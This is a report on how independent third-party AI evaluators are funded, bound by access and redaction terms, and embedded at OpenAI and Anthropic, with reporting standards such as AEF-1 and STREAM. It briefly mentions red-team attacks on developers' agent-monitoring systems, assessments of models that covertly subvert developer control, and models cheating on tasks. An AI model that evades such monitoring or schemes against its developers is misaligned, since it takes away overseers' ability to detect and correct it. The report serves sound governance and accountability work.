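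An evaluator can also keep its tests hidden from a developer that it relies on for access to a model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google can't tune a model to questions it has never seen, but it still decides whether the evaluator can use the model. Personal ties are a separate issue. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used to lead OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. Readers of an AVERI assessment of OpenAI might want to know this, although his former job doesn't give OpenAI control over AVERI.

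Evaluators can also depend on other evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 test of AI agents by an international network of government institutes. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the test. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but nothing in the record shows that it ran any of the models.

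Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Those that designed their own tests but didn't control the necessary computing power, data, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence. This partly follows from the researchers' definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing. They count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but a company's free credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. By this standard, METR's free tokens make it more dependent than its donations do.

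### The incentive argument

Few critics accuse evaluators of inventing results. The more common argument is about incentives:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator.
2. The evaluator needs more work from the developer, or more access to its models.
3. The evaluator has to make choices about scope and method on which competent people could disagree.
4. Those choices will therefore tend to favour the developer.

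Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to use outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members use them "where appropriate", and the law seldom overrides their judgement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party; some do both. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, but they may still be able to pick the auditor.

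A developer that can choose its evaluator can bias the results, even if every evaluator is honest and none worries about losing future work. Suppose five evaluators, because their methods differ, would find that a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% of the time. A developer that knows their methods can hire the first and publish 20%, although the average is 30%. With only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and fewer in any one speciality, a developer may not find one whose methods give a more favourable result.

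Whether evaluators need the developer is more debatable. METR has enough donors to do without fees and has worked with five developers, so it could keep operating if it fell out with one of them. Developers also need evaluators. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and this demand should improve evaluators' bargaining position.

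The terms evaluators currently accept suggest that their independence hasn't improved much yet. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". The short deadlines may be due to rushed launches rather than an attempt to influence anyone, but an evaluator with four days will probably find fewer problems than one with twenty.

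The choices left to an evaluator can greatly affect its results. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator can limit its discretion by making these choices in advance, as UMass Chan does with its scoring criteria and METR did with its standard rule for cheating. Advance rules work less well for exploratory testing, in which evaluators follow up on whatever looks suspicious. They also don't help if the developer's deadline has already narrowed the scope, as happened to SecureBio.

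Evaluators reply that they have reputations to protect. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that named experts who have built public reputations over decades are harder to pressure quietly than anonymous raters. Forum AI is describing its own service, but the argument is plausible when readers can recognise a bad judgement. It is weaker for choices of scope, because readers can't easily tell whether an evaluator left out a question because it was awkward or because time ran out.

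Evaluators' record of unfavourable findings is better evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a staff survey cited by Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also lists two three-week attempts to defeat developers' systems for monitoring their own AI agents, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, the latter carried out jointly with Redwood Research. Both exposed new vulnerabilities. METR continued to work with Anthropic after the criticism in May, reviewing two sections of the company's next risk report that autumn.

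This record shows that an evaluator with ties to developers can criticise them, but such evaluators could still tend to be lenient, even if they published a damaging finding every month. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, that it had "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies". METR stood by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they were wrong. But the omission favoured whichever company would have compared worst and withheld what many readers would have most wanted to know. The incentive argument is most convincing for omissions like this one, which carry little risk for an evaluator and are hard for outsiders to notice.

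Researchers could test for leniency directly by having evaluators with and without ties to a developer assess the same model under the same conditions. Models with public weights would be the easiest to start with.

### The AEF-1 conditions

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum, including METR, SecureBio, AVERI, the research organisation RAND and the nonprofit Transluce, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily.

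AEF-1 prohibits the developer (the "system provider") from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It addresses conflicts of interest mainly by requiring disclosure. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including equity stakes held by the developer's competitors, and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

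Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions on access that an evaluator needs to do good work. The evaluator must at least be able to send the model any prompts it likes, and ideally it can also examine the model's internal workings. It needs enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results, and enough time to be thorough. AEF-1 suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary. The evaluator must also be free to decide the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results, which covers part of what the table above calls publication.

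AEF-1 ends with a checklist that the evaluator can fill in and publish. A disclosure of this kind revealed that SecureBio had four days instead of twenty for its work on Astra. The disclosure didn't get SecureBio more time, but readers who know about the shortfall can give less weight to a failure to find problems.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that its staff contributed to AEF-1, so evaluators helped write the standard readers use to judge them. Evaluators know best what a proper test requires. They also benefit when developers have to provide more access, but strict rules about conflicts of interest would restrict their hiring and fundraising. AEF-1 may therefore be more demanding about access than about conflicts, and its most detailed critic has focused on conflicts.

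### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the connections between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members, who numbered twelve by November. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asked how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. His test of independence, taken from METR's own policy on conflicts of interest, is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every conflict in full.

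Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but not their effects. But he says explicitly that his concern is partly legitimacy, and by METR's test an evaluator can lose public trust even if all its findings are correct.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and so leaves gaps that those fields closed long ago. The clearest gap concerns employment. AEF-1's checklist covers people who work for the developer while they evaluate it, but not those who have just left or are negotiating a job there. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

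Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR's work. One person on a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR still correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A credited contributor to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had left OpenAI for METR, but the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

His link for the job negotiations leads to the disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have gone further than the checklist required in that case. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could also cover both examples. A specific question would still help, because it would make an evaluator less likely to overlook a conflict. Disclosure may not be enough for someone negotiating a job with the company under assessment, and METR could reasonably have taken that person off the assessment.

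AEF-1 prohibits control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly prohibit control by that developer's competitors. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman accepts that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

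An evaluator who has invested in a rival developer could benefit from a harsh assessment, which is the opposite of the bias described in the incentive argument. So readers can't correct for conflicts just by assuming every result is too kind. American heart associations have a rule that would suit such cases. A guideline panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the conflict affects.

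Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is lenient about family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his example, an evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, and the checklist has no question that would reveal this. The Forum could add questions on both points, although an evaluator may not know what its donors own. Readers would still depend on the evaluator to answer candidly. METR sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), so outsiders can't assume that every tie is public.

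His objection about future access is the hardest to meet. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model has an incentive to be lenient with this one, and AEF-1 can't remove that incentive. Asking about it would reveal little, because almost every evaluator of unreleased models would have to give the same answer. METR already acknowledges the incentive in its reports. Removing it would require a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

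### FrontierMath, a commissioned benchmark

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had some of these problems before AEF-1 existed. OpenAI commissioned and owned the first 300 questions, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. No earlier model had scored above 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

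Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying for them. In January 2025, a contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was providing money, but not systematically and without naming the company. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

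OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Even if it kept to this, access to the problems could help it in other ways, such as choosing between versions of a model or adjusting a harness, and its competitors didn't have that access. This doesn't show that o3's score was inflated, but readers in December couldn't check whether it was, and most of them didn't know that OpenAI had access to the problems.

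Epoch then promised to tell future contributors from the start who was funding the work and who would see it. It also arranged to keep the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. When it built Tier 4, it held back 20 of that tier's 50 problems. If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the others, readers would have reason to suspect an unfair advantage.

These sets can detect only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves about 40% of the problems, and OpenAI has the solutions to 250 of them but not to the other 50. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(0.24/250 + 0.24/50), or about 7.6 percentage points, so only a gap of 15 points or more could be clearly distinguished from chance. On Tier 4, with 20 problems held back and 30 not, the gap would have to be nearly 30 points.

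Epoch designed the problems itself and could run its own tests, so it kept much of its organisational control, but it gave up part of its control over publication when it signed the contract. AEF-1 would require an evaluator in the same position to disclose the funding with its results, and so to refuse a contract that prohibited this. FrontierMath doesn't fit neatly into the five parts, because OpenAI's main advantage was access to the test, whereas evaluators usually worry about access to the model.

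### Companies that train models and rank them

Some companies write private test questions and publish rankings of the models they test. They have a conflict of interest when they also sell training data to the developers they rank. Scale AI, for example, promoted its role as an evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute as an efficient way for "model builders" to vet their technology, and those developers are also likely customers for its training data.

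A company that sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models might deliberately favour its best customers, but its rankings could favour them even if everyone acts in good faith. The people who write its test questions may also write its training questions, and the two sets will then resemble each other even if no question appears in both. If the same experts write example answers for training and later grade the models' answers, they may prefer those that sound like their own. Because the test questions are private, outsiders can't easily check for either effect.

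A second group of graders can reveal bias in grading. Suppose company X supplied training data for one model and company Y for another, and both companies' graders compare the same pairs of answers from the two models. X's graders prefer the model X helped train in 60% of the pairs, and Y's graders prefer that model in 48%. Because both groups graded the same answers, the 12-point difference must come from the graders, apart from chance. The comparison can't show which group is more accurate. To find out, the companies would need graders who had done no training work for either model, and they could hire them without making any test questions public.

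## What developers still control in outside assessments

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer must still agree terms with it before studying an unreleased model. Those terms vary widely, even between assessments by the same evaluator. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would send embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working temporarily inside a developer with access to internal systems or staff.

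| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR concentrated on capabilities | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Assessors | METR staff | METR staff | The assessors' staff, in many cases subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Access | The model and its raw reasoning, through an API | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | Selected models, data and systems, and approved employees |
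| Redaction | OpenAI had to approve the whole post | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
| What the evaluator may say about it | METR described the approval terms | Whether the findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affect the conclusions |

The last two entries for OpenAI's programme are Apollo's terms, and the other assessors' may differ.

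### A right to block conclusions

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI also supplied instructions for setting up its coding harness and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

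METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check for confidential information and not try to change the conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

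That right may have covered METR's main conclusion, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, because METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to reach it. If those scores were still confidential, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion. The conclusion was reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to block it, and the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with an alarming one.

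These terms matched OpenAI's existing practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers about their rules for outside evaluators. OpenAI answered that evaluators could freely publish results from their own tests of released models. Results from pre-release testing were covered by a non-disclosure agreement or needed prior approval, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards.

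A developer can also influence a report through the evidence it provides, its redactions and its feedback. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes all three in METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

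The investigators stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

### Free conclusions, redacted evidence

Anthropic gave METR far more information than METR had received about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's public report, this included measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future models and interviews with the responsible staff.

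Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms protected conclusions better than OpenAI's did in June, because Anthropic couldn't block an alarming one. METR published the alarming conclusion that AI was probably responsible for much of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

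But METR had to publish that conclusion without much of the evidence supporting it. It had submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ETV Bharat. METR's public version includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says this table and its other explanations cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

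Anthropic disclosed some details about its unreleased models and withheld others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the public report lists three recent ones and the months their training finished. However, Anthropic gave METR codenames that differ from the ones it uses internally.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Another expert might therefore have disagreed with METR's conclusion, but nobody outside the two organisations can find out. METR says that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

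Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off but said the company was still weighing it. He also stressed that METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions, many of which matched his own.

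McCandlish's second reason is serious, because METR's report was about the danger of AI development moving too fast. But it justifies hiding Anthropic's methods better than hiding how large their effects were. METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A total would be of little use to a rival, although a breakdown by cause could show the rival where to look. Both reasons favoured the same redactions, and Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market that month, so outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for safety and which for business.

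An evaluator can reduce this doubt by judging each redaction separately. METR (2026) did so in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It checked the stated reason for each of the five redactions. In each case, it thought disclosure would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. In November, by contrast, METR told readers that the missing material was important.

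thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders would need much of the evidence Anthropic withheld to check this.

The access was still valuable because it also let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Without this outside comparison, the public would have had only Anthropic's version.

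### The Accenture venture and the fight over publishing

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators more permanent access. He wrote that they should work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as the first such evaluator. Faculty would attack the models to find flaws, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards.

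Anthropic wrote that this access lets embedded evaluators observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and talk to staff, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But it acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that it was still working out many of the details.

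Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wrote that the money would build capacity "in this area", meaning embedded evaluation, while Accenture referred to investment in AI safety more generally. The figure therefore doesn't show how much either company will spend on evaluators at Anthropic. Accenture will also do similar work for other developers, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

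On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they asked that organisations providing these evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture probably fails this condition because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

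Reuters reported that the companies were less permissive about publication in private than in public. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators' staff could take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have a developer's employees observe the embedded teams at work. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed, one person said.

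Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted no approval rights over full reports, redacted only confidential information, and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can give the developer control over much of a report, depending on what the developer counts as confidential.

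On 15 October, Anthropic announced more specific terms for six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

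These terms appear much narrower than the right to redact anything non-public, which still applied to METR's other assessment of Anthropic until the end of October. METR therefore worked at Anthropic under two sets of rules for two weeks. McCandlish said the acceleration assessment had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Whether the new terms would have prevented the November redactions depends on how Anthropic interprets "limited".

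Anthropic's separate rule for new firms, which requires approval of their reports, gives them a reason to be agreeable until Anthropic trusts them enough to drop the requirement. If the rule applies to Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, Faculty will have less freedom to publish than METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to Amodei's essay in September by pledging that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too. OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the published terms at length:

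| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
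| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. In each report, it will explain its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

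OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. The limit on redactions is useful, but it will be hard to enforce when a passage is both confidential and embarrassing. OpenAI could truthfully say the passage is confidential, and Apollo would have no way to prove that embarrassment was a motive for removing it.

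Apollo's terms are strictest on what it learns from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the logs are missing, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or careless remarks. It also means OpenAI learns which remarks Apollo considers important before the public does.

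Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. In the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

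Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

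OpenAI describes the access as deep. It says assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was opening up some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

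OpenAI is offering METR far more access than it did in June, when METR could use the model only through an API. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to pursue. But the critics are right that the access isn't employee-like, because an ordinary employee can read Slack and discuss work with a colleague without asking permission. The access that Anthropic announced for METR in October sounds closer to what Altman promised, although announcements by either company are weak evidence of what evaluators will be able to do in practice.

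### The dismissed employees

The restrictions on talking to staff came soon after a dispute over employees' contact with outside evaluators. In October, CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for, in a spokesperson's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

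Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his characterisation. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with assessors, and that close collaboration with independent safety organisations was a core part of its safety work.

Both sides could be describing the same conduct. An employee might send an evaluator internal material that he thinks the evaluation needs, and the company might treat this as a breach of its confidentiality rules. An outsider would need to know what the employees shared, what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and whether it had punished similar breaches that didn't involve evaluators to judge between the accounts, but none of this is public.

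The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff may not know exactly what is allowed. Balesni's report of fear inside the company comes from one party to the dispute, but the worry is plausible. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who meets only approved employees may miss the people most likely to disagree with the company.

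After the November announcement, all three criticised the new programme, saying its structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

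### Why a later assessment may not repeat an earlier one

Separate negotiations also make results hard to compare over time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. The paper also argues that a finding should apply only within a defined "evaluation boundary", which specifies the version of the system, its uses, its safeguards and whatever the evaluator left out. If the developer and the evaluator set a new boundary each time, two findings about the same developer may overlap very little in what they cover.

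METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the subject of outside assessments can change from one to the next. METR's *Updates* includes reviews of two reports on sabotage risk, an attack on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and a review of what Anthropic wrote about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Each may be valuable, but a reader couldn't use them together to track a trend.

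METR's two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research, published in May and November 2026, are the nearest thing to a series, but METR had different evidence for each. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had seen only some of it, through other collaborations. By November, METR had also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. If the second verdict is harsher, the risk may have grown, Anthropic may have described it less accurately, or METR may have seen more evidence.

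Differences in access also make it harder to compare companies. METR attacked monitoring systems at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, but counting the weaknesses it found would not show which company monitors its agents better, because one person carried out the first attack and two carried out the second, on a different system. Reuters reported a proposal that would make such comparisons rarer by preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so a ban on whole organisations evidently wasn't adopted, though a ban on individuals still could be.

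Readers can't compare what evaluators say about redactions. In March, METR counted every redaction, but in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered several companies, it mentioned only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without a specific note in the text. A report with no redaction notices may therefore be missing more material than one with five. Any of the companies could also have withdrawn from the project partway through.

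Some evaluators manage to repeat their tests on later models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments of whether models deceive or sabotage their developers. Because Apollo had tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, it could report that a later model had similarly low rates of this behaviour. But Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which is listed with the same date as GPT-5.3-Codex, so readers can't use Apollo's work to compare those two models.

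OpenAI and METR may soon have trouble comparing two assessments. They have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI intends to be broader than the one in October. Suppose the first had found six weaknesses in three weeks and the second finds eight in six weeks. The monitoring could have become better or worse, because the second team would have had more time and more to attack. If the second team spends its first three weeks on the original system, with the same access as before, and finds only two weaknesses, the fall from six to two is good evidence of improvement. METR can plan such a repeat, but it needs OpenAI to grant the same access again.

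## What evaluation reports should disclose

An evaluator may learn a great deal inside a developer, but readers learn only what reaches the published report. To compare one report with another, they need nine facts from each:

| Fact | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the tested model is the one on sale |
| Test version | Whether the questions changed |
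| Items excluded | Whether the evaluator removed faulty questions or merely hard ones |
| Harness | Whether different tools, memory or limits moved the score |
| Elicitation | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort |
| Scoring | Whether new marking or averaging moved the score |
| Sample size | How much a single answer matters |
| Uncertainty | Whether a gap is larger than chance would produce |
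| Evaluator's ties | Who could have influenced the evaluator's choices |

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, covers most of this list and adds the purpose of the test. It recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. When two models have answered the same questions, a report could also state how many questions only one model got right, counted separately for each model, which can't be worked out from the two scores.

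Disclosing a fact about an evaluation doesn't always make its effect on the results obvious. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test made by SecureBio and stated that the model had to choose a single answer to each question. The older o1 and the new o3 both scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that SecureBio later ran both models in a harder format, which required them to pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI couldn't have warned readers that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended format, because SecureBio published its recommendation afterwards, but it could have warned them that scores in an easy format may reach a ceiling.

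### Three reporting schemes

Several groups have turned lists like this into forms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it and with what access. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel et al., 2026) describes a public database that gathers results from many sources and flags what is missing.

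| | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let outsiders judge a developer's chemical and biological tests | Explain the context of an audit | Compare results across models and sources |
| Fields | 28 criteria on the threat, test and grading, elicitation, performance, baseline and interpretation | Justifications, assumptions and limitations, plus auditors, scope, method, access, integrity and review | None compulsory; software checks 28 fields for completeness and a few settings needed to repeat a test |
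| Who fills it in | Developer or evaluator | Auditor | Mostly software, from existing records |
| Main gap | Evaluator's conflicts of interest, which AEF-1 covers | Exact test settings | Anything that nobody published |

STREAM sets a minimum standard and a full-credit standard for each criterion. At a minimum, a report must identify the model versions tested and state whether any was identical to the released model, so OpenAI's original o1 system card would have failed. If the developer tested only an earlier version, full credit requires an estimate of how its capabilities differ from those of the released model. A report must also give the number of questions the model answered. For full credit, it must explain how the developer chose them if it didn't use the whole test. The report itself must include all of this, so that readers don't have to look for the benchmark's original paper.

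Audit Cards, unlike STREAM, include the conditions under which a finding expires, such as further training of the model. These conditions resemble the re-evaluation triggers that Abraham and Bucknall proposed, except that the auditor would set them in advance for each finding.

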